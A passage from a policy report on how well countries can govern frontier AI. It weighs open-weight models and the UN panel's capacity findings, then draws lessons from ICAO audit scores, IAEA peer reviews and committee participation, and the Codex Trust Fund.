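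This delay is short compared with the time international rule-making takes. ICAO's distress-tracking rule took two years, so a country that waited seven months for a comparable open-weight model could still study it well before a committee on that timetable finished. The country could also examine the model's internals or retrain it to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, which developers of closed models rarely permit. No foreign government could cut off access to a copy the country had already downloaded.

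This arrangement has limits. The largest open-weight models need specialised hardware, which many countries would have to rent. Outsiders also cannot learn from an open model how well a company protects its own closed model, for example by monitoring users and blocking their accounts. And the arrangement depends on developers, most of them in one country, continuing to publish their best work. If a government or a company decided that the next model was too dangerous to release openly, outsiders would be left with older models as the frontier advanced.

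The UN panel also warns that open release creates risks, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can neither monitor what they do nor withdraw the model.

### What the UN panel found

The panel concluded in its July 2026 report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Most UN members therefore depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". The finding about advanced economies is plausible, given what Britain has to pay to staff a single institute.

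The finding is an expert judgement, however, and the figures that accompany it mostly measure something other than capacity. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries are absent from the major discussions on AI governance, and reports that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. But a state can take part in those discussions without understanding the subject, or publish a strategy without employing anyone who could test a model. The panel thinks capacity is poorly measured, because the usual frameworks count investments, training programmes and institutions but miss much of what makes them effective.

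In November 2026 the panel followed up with a more optimistic brief on capacity-building. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. Building its own need not mean competing at the frontier. The panel says that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It considers data the investment with the most reuse value and currently the least funding. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that single-task systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

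According to the July report, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The screening worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified. People who run such a programme learn to check an AI system against local conditions and notice when it fails, and a regulator needs both skills.

But these are mostly ways to benefit from AI. A health ministry can become very good at choosing and monitoring a screening tool without learning how to tell whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. The brief says frontier models need effective guardrails before and during deployment, and a country that takes one of these approaches will usually have to rely on someone else to check those guardrails. Some of the July report's suggestions address this gap more directly, including national and regional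 AI safety institutes and temporary postings that would let regulators work alongside technical specialists. The panel also thinks countries may have to form coalitions to pool the money, chips and talent that AI development now requires.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* disputes the panel's premise that wider adoption of AI helps countries catch up. It argues that the UN has long treated AI adoption as a condition of development and favoured private investment and cross-border data flows, which could make poorer countries more reliant on outside technology. This objection applies more strongly to using existing systems than to adapting open models, which a country can keep and run itself. However, a country that adapts them on rented chips would still depend on the chips' owner.

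### Three thresholds

A standards body could ask whether a state's companies build frontier models, whether the state runs an institute that tests them, and whether it has a regulator with legal powers over them. The numbers below are approximate.

| Threshold | States that pass | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Builds frontier models | 2 | The United States and China |
| Runs a testing institute | About 11 | Britain and ten others, including France and Japan |
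| Has a regulator with legal powers over general-purpose AI | About 30 | The 27 EU members, China, South Korea and perhaps a few more |

The number of states that build frontier models is the most certain of these counts. A stricter definition might leave only the United States, because the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. Counting every country where the UN panel mentions a large open-weight model would raise the number to about eight, but most of those models are far from the frontier.

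The number of institutes is a reliable count of organisations, but not of states with frontier AI capacity. Only Britain and the United States clearly have institutes that regularly examine leading American models before release.

The number of countries that meet the regulatory threshold depends most on how the threshold is defined. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine the companies that provide them. China has binding rules for generative AI services, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Many other countries have data protection or consumer protection authorities that could act against an AI company under general laws, and including them would bring the count above a hundred. Those authorities can punish a company for misusing personal data, but few could require it to show that a model is safe before releasing it.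 The United States is hard to place because some of its states have passed laws on frontier AI, but the federal government relied on a request when it wanted developers to keep models from British testers.

No state clearly passes all three tests of building, evaluating and regulating frontier AI. The United States builds and evaluates frontier models, but its federal government has no dedicated frontier AI regulator. China builds and regulates them, but evaluates them through state-backed laboratories rather than a British-style institute. France has an institute and falls under the EU's rules, while Britain has only an institute. Around 40 states pass at least one test, and roughly 150 of the UN's 193 members pass none.

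Even the figure of 30 for regulation overstates how many states have their own capacity. The 27 EU members share a single regulator for general-purpose models, the European Commission, so most of them pass without having had to hire their own frontier AI specialists.

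## What audits show about national regulators in aviation and nuclear safety

A state can belong to ICAO or the IAEA without having a competent regulator, so comparing their memberships (193 and about 180) with the roughly 30 countries that have AI regulators may overstate how far behind AI is. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well its members oversee aviation safety.

### How ICAO audits a state

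ICAO started the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors check whether a state's authorities can make airlines, airports and air traffic controllers follow the rules.

Their main tool is a list of protocol questions, 790 of them in the edition that auditors used from 2022 to 2024. One asks whether the state has a mechanism for giving each oversight authority enough staff. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, every question belongs to one of eight audit areas, which are the subjects a regulator deals with:

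- legislation and regulations
- the organisation of civil aviation authorities
- personnel licensing and training
- aircraft operations
- airworthiness
- accident investigation
- air navigation services
- aerodromes

Each question also belongs to one of eight "critical elements", the parts of an oversight system that a state needs for every subject. The first five cover setting the system up, for instance by passing a law and training inspectors. The other three cover using it to license firms, inspect them and get problems fixed.

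A full audit takes roughly two weeks. The auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and the state has to supply the evidence. If it cannot, ICAO issues a finding. The state must correct every deficiency listed in the finding to close it, and gets no credit for partial corrections.

The effective implementation (EI) score is the percentage of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily. Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, which leaves 700, and that 474 of its answers are satisfactory:

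EI = 474 ÷ 700 × 100 = 67.7%

This country has 226 findings and would need 51 more satisfactory answers to reach 75%. Every question carries the same weight, whether it concerns training records or the power to suspend an airline. ICAO partly compensates by separately scoring "priority" questions, where a failure can point to urgent safety problems.

After the audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan to remove the causes of the audit's findings, then sends ICAO evidence of what it has done. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its headquarters, but for other findings it sends experts on a validation mission. The state's score rises only once ICAO has accepted the evidence. Scores can rise quickly. Nigeria's went from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

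ICAO declares a significant safety concern when a state lets a firm or person keep using a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. Such problems are too dangerous to leave to a corrective action plan, so the state has to take immediate measures. ICAO also gives the technical details to all its members so that they can protect themselves.

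### Laws improve faster than enforcement

In a paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) put the global average at 67.71% at the end of 2024. The USOAP results report gives 68.67% for the same date, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. ICAO put the 2025 average at 69%, so the average may have risen by more than a point that year or hardly at all, depending on which 2024 figure is right.

ICAO also counted 86 states with a score of 75% or higher, about 45% of its members. If a competent regulator is one that scores at least 75%, most ICAO members lack one. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a state with that score can still fail 175 of 700 questions. Even so, ICAO plainly operates without strong regulators in all 193 member states. It had also been setting standards for about half a century before it began these audits, so it did not wait for its members to prove their competence. The rise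 in accidents that led to USOAP suggests that this did harm.

The scores for the critical elements, from ICAO, say more than the average does.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access and powers | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed national rules in line with ICAO's | 65.8% | 74.9% |
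| 3. State system and functions | Authorities with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures and equipment for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a person or firm starts operating | 69.4% | 74.0% |
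| 7. Surveillance | Regular inspections after that | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Getting problems fixed, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Scores for the five elements that cover setting up a system rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years. Scores for the three that cover using it rose by an average of 3.7, and resolution of safety issues, already the second-lowest in 2014, rose by 2. The difference makes sense, because a ministry can copy another country's aviation law in a few months, but it has to inspect its airlines every year and sometimes ground one. About 40% of states have no working procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines and suspensions, when an airline fails to correct a deficiency in time.

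ICAO's distress-tracking rule fits the same pattern. A third of states have not ensured that their airlines have proper systems for controlling flights, which include tracking aircraft and locating one in distress. That finding covers more than the distress rule, so the share of states failing on the rule itself may be smaller. But it shows that practice can fall far short of a Standard years after the Council adopts it. An AI body that measured its members' progress by counting new laws would probably overestimate that progress.

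### Regulators short of inspectors

The score of 63.21% for qualified technical personnel mostly measures qualifications and training, not whether regulators have enough people. The question about having enough staff belongs to the third element, and ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025) reports a lower global score for it, 41.71%, which means that only about two in five states pass.

States score 67.57% on the question about funding and 53.51% on the related one about attracting, recruiting and keeping qualified technical staff. A fair number of states therefore seem able to fund their regulator but still cannot keep inspectors. ICAO blames higher pay in industry, in international organisations and sometimes in other parts of the same government. It says the main obstacle to effective oversight is the lack of a mechanism for securing enough staff.

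The shortage affects some specialities more than others. In 63% of states, the aerodrome regulator has too few staff to do its job. Fewer than a quarter of states have a proper training programme for accident investigators. Airworthiness scores highest of any audit area, at 82.5%, yet only 40% of states have properly implemented a training programme for their airworthiness inspectors.

Airline inspection is a well-established profession, and aviation has had decades to train inspectors. An AI regulator would hire from a much younger field, in which even Britain's well-funded institute pays less than AI companies do.

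### Differences between regions

ICAO publishes the average for each critical element in each of its seven regions. The table shows the averages for four of the eight elements at the end of 2024.

| ICAO region | Legislation | Qualified personnel | Surveillance | Resolution of safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 67.3% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Middle East | 83.7% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 60.9% |
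| South America | 78.3% | 65.7% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 74.5% | 64.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0% | 57.1% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 59.8% | 46.4% | 37.6% |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 61.0% | 48.5% | 35.7% |

Western and Central Africa scores almost as high as Europe on legislation but about half as high on resolving safety issues. The regions' scores for qualified personnel are within about ten points of each other. The two African regions scored below 35% on personnel in 2014 and have caught up a great deal since, but better training has not yet brought their enforcement close to the level elsewhere.

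Regional averages also hide large differences between countries. The United States and Canada share a region with small Caribbean islands. Asia and Pacific includes both Singapore and Tuvalu, and ICAO has never audited Tuvalu.

### Concerns in six states

At the end of 2024, nine significant safety concerns remained unresolved in six states, which ICAO names as Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight of the nine dated from 2022–2024. In those three years, ICAO identified eleven new concerns and states resolved five. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one more concern identified in 2025.

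Six is far fewer than the hundred or so members without a score of 75%, because ICAO reserves these declarations for immediate risks and most weak regulators never receive one. ICAO explains that a declaration means the state is not overseeing safety well enough to ensure that ICAO's Standards work in practice. It doesn't mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe.

Russia's inclusion on the list is surprising because it designs and builds its own airliners. Its engineers could contribute to a technical standard. But a state that can build airliners or frontier AI may still be unable to regulate them.

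### How far to trust the trend

Many of the scores are old. ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to visit every member once. States also ask for delays, and ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, lists seven postponements and 20 completed activities in 2025. In the same issue, the official in charge of the programme says there is a clear need to explore time limits on old audit results, but ICAO has made no decision.

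The average also leaves out a few states that may be among the weakest. ICAO has never audited Tuvalu, Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan or Yemen. Afghanistan and Iraq have had only a review of their documents, which doesn't produce a score.

ICAO compared consecutive audits of the same states since 2014. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34, for an overall average gain of 4.94 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits improve oversight. They may, but the figures have no comparison group, and ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by risk, so the states in the sample are not typical.

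The 39 declines deserve more attention than ICAO gives them. For a country with 700 applicable questions, a fall of 15 percentage points means more than 100 fewer satisfactory answers. Some regulators presumably lost inspectors. Others may have failed to keep up with changes in ICAO's rules, since a third of member states have trouble amending their aviation laws or regulations in time. Rules for frontier AI would probably have to change faster than aviation rules, so a regulator that was competent when it joined an AI body might not stay competent for long.

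It is also hard to say how much the audits have improved safety. There have been fewer fatal accidents than in ICAO's projection, which is based on the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999. But aircraft and their equipment improved over the same period, and ICAO lists better technology among the causes of the decline.

### Who carries out the audits

ICAO does not have enough staff for the audits, so it asks members to lend it specialists. At the end of 2024, it had 114 auditors on its roster. About two-thirds were 50 or older and hardly any were under 40, so ICAO will soon have to replace much of the roster.

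Eight states lend experts to ICAO for long periods: Canada, China, the Dominican Republic, France, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The European Union's aviation safety agency does too. ICAO thanks 31 states for lending experts for shorter assignments. Its list includes Martinique, which is part of France, so the real number is probably 30, or about 16% of the membership.

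The list includes Botswana, Chad, Mauritania, Namibia and Togo, none of which builds airliners. An inspector who has spent years certifying airlines in a small country can judge whether another government certifies them properly. Many of the protocol questions are about laws, records, budgets and procedures, and an AI body could find people in many countries to ask similar questions. It would have more trouble finding auditors who could judge whether a regulator had understood the test results for a frontier model.

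### Peer reviews at the IAEA

The IAEA's closest counterpart to USOAP is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), a voluntary review that began in 2006. The government first assesses its own regulator against the IAEA safety standards. A team of senior regulators from other countries and IAEA staff then visits for a week or two to interview officials and observe inspections. The team makes recommendations where the country falls short of the standards, suggests other improvements and notes good practices for others to copy, but the IAEA has no equivalent of the EI score. A follow-up mission usually comes a few years later.

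Dozens of countries have invited a review mission, including the United States, China, France and Japan. EU law requires member states to invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulation at least every ten years. Elsewhere, a government that knows its regulator is weak can choose not to invite one, so the reviews cannot show how good the world's nuclear regulators are on average.

Staffing comes up repeatedly in these reviews too. In 2016, for example, a team advised Japan's nuclear regulator to attract competent and experienced staff and to build up its expertise through training and research.

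An earlier mission to Japan suggests that a short visit can miss serious problems. In 2007, reviewers found that the country had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety, although they wanted it to clarify the roles of its two main safety bodies. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan replaced them with a new authority in 2012. Reviewers can read a law and interview staff in two weeks, but they may not find out whether officials dare to contradict a powerful company. They would face the same difficulty with officials who regulate AI developers.

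Only about 30 IAEA members operate power reactors. Nearly all the others use radioactive material in hospitals or industry, which requires only a much smaller regulator. The IAEA's standards for power reactors therefore depend mainly on about 30 national regulators, plus those in countries preparing to build their first plant. About as many countries have a regulator for general-purpose AI, so the IAEA is a more encouraging precedent than its total membership suggests. But the comparison makes AI regulation look somewhat stronger than it is, because most of the countries counted for AI share one regulator, while each country with reactors has its own.

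### High scores and the ability to write rules

An EI score is reasonable evidence that an oversight system exists, but weaker evidence that it works well. ICAO describes the score as based on a sample of its standards, and a few hundred questions cannot cover all of them. Regulators also prepare for the audit. In air navigation, ICAO has found that they often write their technical guidance to mirror the protocol questions, which leaves it unclear what an inspector should verify or how. In 2026, more than 110 auditors took a course that covered, in part, how to tell processes that people use from those that exist only on paper.

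The score is a poor measure of whether a state could help write a new standard. If a country neither designs nor manufactures aircraft, ICAO skips the questions about those activities and leaves them out of the calculation. Such a country could score 100% without employing anyone who could certify a new airliner. This is fair, because overseeing a small airline doesn't require that skill. But two countries with the same high score may differ greatly in what they could contribute to a drafting committee.

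USOAP does examine one skill that comes closer to judging a draft, which is identifying where national rules differ from ICAO's Standards. Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying these differences and notifying ICAO. Even more states struggle to publish the significant differences for pilots and airlines, with 80% having trouble.

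## Who sits on standards committees and who shapes the text

A government that can judge a draft standard also needs a way to act on its judgement. Committee dominance occurs when a few states shape standards out of proportion to their number. They may do this by holding most of the seats, sending more people to meetings, writing most of the comments and drafts, or supplying the chairs. These advantages do not always go together. For example, an American chairs the IAEA's transport committee, but the United States submitted 12 comments on a recent guide to reactor design, while Morocco submitted 19.

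### Seats at the IAEA

Any IAEA member can join the agency's five safety standards committees, but most members don't. *End of Term Report* (Gandhi, 2024) counted 57 states on the Nuclear Safety Standards Committee in 2021–2023, just under a third of the membership. The committee is less exclusive than that share suggests, because only about 30 countries operate power reactors, so at least 25 of the 57 had none.

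The numbers are similar for transport, in IAEA's *TRANSSC Membership* (2025), and for radiation safety, in IAEA's *RASSC Membership*.

| IAEA body | States | Share of about 180 members |
|---|---|---|
| Transport committee, November 2025 | 62 (9 of them only by correspondence) | 34% |
| Radiation committee, 2021–2023 | 60 (8 of them only by correspondence) | 33% |
| Nuclear safety committee, 2021–2023 | 57 | 32% |
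| Commission on Safety Standards, current term | 26 | 14% |

The figure for radiation is the most worrying of these because nearly every country has hospitals that use radiation, whereas a country without reactors can reasonably skip a committee on reactor safety. Only four of the radiation committee's 60 states were African (Algeria, Egypt, Libya and South Africa), while 24, or 40%, belonged to the European Union, whose members make up 15% of the IAEA.

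The Commission on Safety Standards, which reviews the committees' work, is smaller and more senior. States nominate high officials from their regulators, and the Director General appoints them for four years. According to IAEA's *Terms of Reference CSS*, the Director General tries to balance regional approaches and experience. The membership can still favour states with nuclear power plants. IAEA's *CSS Membership*, for the 2020–2023 term, includes Japan, South Korea, Morocco, Pakistan, Russia, Slovakia, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven of these thirteen operated power reactors, compared with about one in six of all IAEA members. The exceptions were Morocco and Turkey, which was still building its first plant.

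This is roughly appropriate for reactor standards, but the Commission also handles standards on radioactive waste, transport and medical sources, for which running a reactor is a much weaker qualification.

### Who can afford to take part

Membership is open, but the rules favour richer states because governments normally pay their own delegates' costs and the committees work in English. English can be a problem even for well-staffed regulators. Germany complained that the language of one draft guide was "very complicated and not always understandable" and asked the IAEA to have its editors look at it sooner.

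Cost doesn't fully explain who sits on these committees. A state can save money by naming only a corresponding member, who comments in writing. Nine states have done this on the transport committee, including Ireland and Saudi Arabia, which could easily pay for the flights. The full members include Guinea, Mauritania, Tajikistan and Dominica. The IAEA's rules allow its Deputy Director General to make exceptions on costs, which may be how some of the poorer members can take part. The rich states that don't attend probably ship too little radioactive material to see a need for full membership.

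States also differ in how many people they can call on. Russia lists a representative and three alternates for the transport committee. Guinea, Mauritania and Tajikistan each list one person, so if that person is ill or changes jobs, the country may miss a meeting.

A membership list doesn't show who attends meetings. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) records that 74 people from 49 countries and five international organisations attended one meeting of a sister committee, which reviews guidance on nuclear security. If each organisation sent at least one person, at most 69 people came from the 49 countries, so at least 29 of those countries sent only one delegate. A lone delegate has to follow every draft on the agenda, including those outside their speciality.

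### Reserved seats on the IAEA's Board

Unlike the open committees, the IAEA's Board of Governors is limited to 35 members. It approves the agency's top two tiers of standards, the principles and the requirements. The IAEA's statute reserves ten seats for the states most advanced in atomic technology. It also divides the world into eight regions, and the outgoing Board adds the most advanced state from any region not represented among those ten. In practice, these rules fill 13 seats. All IAEA member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms, half of them each year. In September 2025 they elected eleven, including Niger, Jordan, Peru and the Philippines (IAEA (2025)).

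The regional clause makes "most advanced" partly a relative standard, so each part of the world gets at least one state that knows the technology fairly well. Australia has no power reactors, but it has long held a designated seat as the most advanced state in South East Asia and the Pacific. An AI body could copy this. Reserving seats for the ten leading AI states would probably leave out Africa altogether, while adding a regional clause would bring in the most advanced African state, even if it was far behind the leaders.

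The clause guarantees a region a seat, but the state that holds it has no duty to represent its neighbours. Board members also don't usually rewrite technical text, which reaches them after the committees have finished it.

### Seats at ICAO

ICAO's Council has three categories of elected seats. Part I is for states "of chief importance in air transport", Part II for those that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and Part III for geographic representation. According to ICAO, members elected ten states to Part I, twelve to Part II and fourteen to Part III in September 2025. The ten in Part I are the G7 countries plus Australia, Brazil and China. Part II includes several developing countries, such as Egypt, India and Nigeria.

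The ICAO Council now has 40 seats instead of 36. ICAO's members agreed on the enlargement in 2016, but 128 states had to ratify it, and Ecuador became the 128th only in June 2026 (CAPA, *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states*, 2026). In November the members elected Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Turkey. Adding four seats took ten years, so the founders of an AI body should not count on correcting a bad seat formula later.

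Unlike the IAEA's designated states, ICAO's leading states have to win election to its Council. Russia lost its Council seat in 2022, and *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) does not list it among the 40 members. But Russia has kept a role in the technical work because it nominated one of the 19 members of the Air Navigation Commission, which reviews draft standards before the Council adopts them.

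The Commission looks quite different from the Council. The table compares them using the ICAO list of commissioners for October 2026 and the count of African Council members from allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026).

| Group | Share of ICAO's 193 members | Seats on the Council (40) | Nominees on the Commission (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten Part I states | 5% | 10 (25%) | 9 (47%) |
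| African states | 28% | 9 (23%) | 2 (11%) |

Every Part I state except Italy has a nominee on the Commission. African states have nearly their proportionate share of seats on the Council but well under half of that share on the Commission, where only Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda have nominees. So the leading aviation states have the largest share of seats in the body that reviews the wording.

The commissioners are supposed to act independently, and some surely do. But a commissioner who spent a career at a large regulator will tend to know what that regulator can manage, and may know much less about an authority with six inspectors. The Commission will soon grow to 21 members, which would give ICAO a chance to appoint two people who have worked at small authorities.

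Specialist panels do much of the drafting before a text reaches the Commission. One of them, the Dangerous Goods Panel, works on the rules for carrying hazardous cargo by air. ICAO's *Dangerous Goods Panel (DGP)* (2025) lists the panel's members, who include nominees of Argentina, Australia, Brazil and Canada. Australia's nominee is a dangerous goods inspector at its national regulator. At a working group meeting in October 2018, 15 states had representatives and five more had observers, according to *ICAO gets working on 2021 rules*. Those 20 states were about a tenth of ICAO's membership. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers and pilots' unions also had representatives there through their international associations.

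Following this one panel's subject properly takes more than one trip a year. The first item on the panel's *Detailed Agenda* (2025) is aligning ICAO's rules with the United Nations recommendations on transporting dangerous goods, which a different committee writes in Geneva. A state that takes part only at ICAO therefore sees much of the text after others have negotiated it. A Federal Register notice (2025) announced American public meetings to prepare for four international meetings that year: a working group in Delhi, the panel itself in Montréal and two sessions in Geneva. The four international meetings add up to about 23 working days.

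American delegates also have a lot of help. FAA's *Order 1240.16* tells agency staff on ICAO panels to coordinate across the US government so that they have all the relevant technical expertise, and to keep in mind the agency's "larger global leadership objectives". Any well-run ministry would like to do the same, but this support means that an American seat is not equivalent to a small state's.

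### Who comments on a draft

Written comments are the best record of who tries to change a text, and the IAEA keeps tables of them. Its *Resolutions of MSs’ comments* (2022) covers 350 comments from twelve states on a draft guide to protecting people from radiation through the design of nuclear power plants.

| State | Comments | Power reactors in operation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 158 | Yes |
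| United Kingdom | 49 | Yes |
| Finland | 37 | Yes |
| Russia | 25 | Yes |
| Morocco | 19 | No |
| Israel | 18 | No |
| Indonesia | 16 | No |
| United States | 12 | Yes |
| Japan | 7 | Yes |
| Belarus | 4 | Yes |
| India | 4 | Yes |
| Pakistan | 1 | Yes |

Germany wrote 45% of the comments, and the top three states wrote 70%. A standard measure of concentration is the "effective number" of participants, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

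350² ÷ (158² + 49² + 37² + … + 1²) ≈ 4.0

The comments were therefore as concentrated as if four states had sent equal numbers and everyone else had stayed silent.

The states that in a sense dominated the comments are not the ones one would expect. Germany was about to leave nuclear power, and it shut its last reactors in April 2023. The United States, which has the world's largest reactor fleet, commented less than each of three countries that have no power reactors. France, China, South Korea and Canada are not on the list. Some of them may have had no need to comment because they were content with the draft or had experts on the team that wrote it.

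Morocco and Indonesia have no nuclear power plants, but together they sent 35 comments on a draft about how to design them. This is encouraging because a regulator can evidently learn enough to criticise a draft before its country has the technology.

The twelve states that commented make up only about 7% of the IAEA's membership. A 2025 draft on how regulators should learn from experience concerns every nuclear regulator, including those in countries without reactors, but IAEA's *Form for Comments DS547 Regulatory Experience Feedback Management* (2025) lists only seven commenting states: Canada, Finland, Germany, Iran, Japan, Pakistan and Russia. Committee members can also raise points in meetings, so these tables do not capture all participation. They do show that money for travel is not the main obstacle, since sending a comment requires no travel and far more states sit on the committees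 than send comments.

The time for comments may also shrink. In December 2025, the Commission on Safety Standards supported replacing two stages of review with one and cutting the review period from 120 days to 60, according to the Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025). The IAEA has good reason to move faster, since it has more than 130 standards to keep up to date and now plans to review them every five years. But 60 days is tight for a regulator with only one person to read drafts in between other duties, and a single stage would leave no later round in which to catch a mistake.

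### What the comments change

The number of comments is a poor guide to influence. The IAEA classified 40% of the 350 comments as editorial, 20% as requests for clarification, and only a quarter as technical.

Some single comments did a lot more than dozens of others. The draft on reactor design asked designers to demonstrate that "design basis accidents", those a plant must be built to withstand, would have at most minor radiological effects and never require measures such as evacuation. The US regulator objected that American rules include some accidents with core damage in this category, and it asked for an exception. The experts who went through the comments proposed to delete the whole demonstration instead. Of the American comments, this was probably worth more than all the corrections to terminology that other states sent in. It also removed a recommendation for everyone because it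 didn't fit one country's system. (The experts kept the advice on dose limits for workers.)

Finland got a new paragraph added on keeping stray objects out of a plant's pipes, where they can damage equipment and raise radiation levels. Germany asked for an expert meeting because the draft had too many gaps to fix by correspondence, and the IAEA held one.

States that sent many comments did not always get the changes they wanted. On the 2025 draft guide about learning from experience, the IAEA rejected eight of Germany's first eleven comments, usually because it thought the draft or another publication already covered the point. Pakistan suggested adding performance indicators, and the IAEA wrote a sentence allowing regulators to define some. Russia wanted the guide to mention cancelling excessive requirements. The IAEA replied that each regulator should decide whether to tighten or loosen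 its rules, and chose neutral wording.

The IAEA's *DS539 MS Comments Comment Resolution Table* (2025), which covers comments on the draft licensing guide, shows the same thing. Mexico proposed saying that nuclear activities should take place only with proper authorisation, and the IAEA put this at the start of a paragraph. Canada, which has a much larger nuclear industry, wanted licensing to treat the environment as a concern alongside safety, security and safeguards. The IAEA refused because most member states treat the environment as part of safety and many assign it to a different regulator. In that case, the majority's practice outweighed an expert state's preference, even though most of the states in that majority had probably not submitted comments.

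That depended on IAEA staff knowing how other countries work. Staff can protect silent members this way only where those members' practices are known and fairly settled. Most countries have no practice yet in frontier AI, so a secretariat would have little basis for questioning a detailed proposal from the United States or China.

### Chairs and drafters

A chair has no extra vote but can decide which objections need more discussion. At the IAEA, the Deputy Director General appoints each committee's chair from among its members. The chair helps write the report on each meeting and attends the Commission on Safety Standards, so the Commission hears about a committee's disagreements partly through the chair.

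The chairs have often come from experienced regulators in rich countries. In the 2020–2023 term, a Canadian chaired the Commission and a Finn chaired the radiation committee. David Pstrak, an American, chaired the transport committee in that term and still held the post in November 2025. The records contain no sign that any of them favoured their own country. Continuity is useful in a technical committee, but it also means that few people learn how to chair one.

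ICAO's record is a little more mixed. Canada nominated the current president of the Air Navigation Commission, while Spain and Côte d'Ivoire nominated the two vice-presidents. A Canadian also chaired the 2018 working group on dangerous goods.

First drafts matter too, because later participants mostly react to what is already written. Secretariats write some of these drafts, as states do. For the Dangerous Goods Panel's October 2025 meeting, the panel's secretary presented the first six working papers (ICAO (2025)), including a proposed amendment clarifying what states must do to oversee dangerous cargo. Drafting by the secretariat can help states that lack specialists, if the staff know what a small regulator can manage.

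Committees dominated by operators of a technology sometimes consider the needs of newcomers. Gandhi reports that when the IAEA's nuclear safety committee ended its 2021–2023 term, its suggestions for the next term included considering publications better suited to "embarking" states, which are planning their first nuclear plant. One idea was to replace an existing guide on management systems with something more useful to those states. The committee already had plenty of other work, having approved 17 proposals for new or revised texts in three years.

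### Paying for delegates to attend

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, has tried the most obvious remedy for unequal participation, which is to pay for officials to travel to its meetings. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization, set up Codex in 1963. Poorer exporting countries gained a strong reason to take part in 1995, when World Trade Organization rules made Codex standards a benchmark in disputes over food safety. From 2004 to 2015, the first Codex Trust Fund covered travel costs for officials from developing countries and countries in economic transition.

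Evaluators credited the fund with bringing more countries to committee meetings, but they had much less evidence on whether the new delegates changed any standards. This is partly because they could count delegates from a list but had to trace a clause through several drafts to find out who changed it. Attendance might also have risen without the fund, since the trade rules gave governments other reasons to send delegates.

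In 2016 a second fund replaced the first. It gives countries multi-year grants to build up the national offices and committees that prepare their positions on Codex drafts. FAO and the World Health Organization had evidently concluded that paying for delegates' travel was not enough. A delegate who arrives without data, instructions or a written position can learn a good deal, but is unlikely to change the text.

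Attendance matters when a body votes. In July 2012, Codex adopted residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The United States had pushed for the limits, while the European Union and China opposed them. If two more opponents had attended, the vote would have been tied. A fund that pays for attendance can therefore decide an outcome even if the delegates it supports never speak.

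Such votes are rare, and the IAEA's committees work by consensus, where a delegate who has nothing to say has about as much effect as an absent one. The first Codex fund probably achieved little more than attendance. The IAEA's comment tables are consistent with this, since few states submit written comments even though doing so is free. Travel money is probably worthwhile as a supplement once a country has somebody at home who can read the drafts.

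### Companies in the delegation

States sometimes give seats in their delegations to business representatives rather than officials. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, examined the delegations at a 2017 meeting of the environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. It found that 31% of the countries had direct business interests among their representatives. This is easy in shipping because some small states have large ship registries that private companies run for them. The Marshall Islands' registry, one of the world's largest, operates from Virginia.

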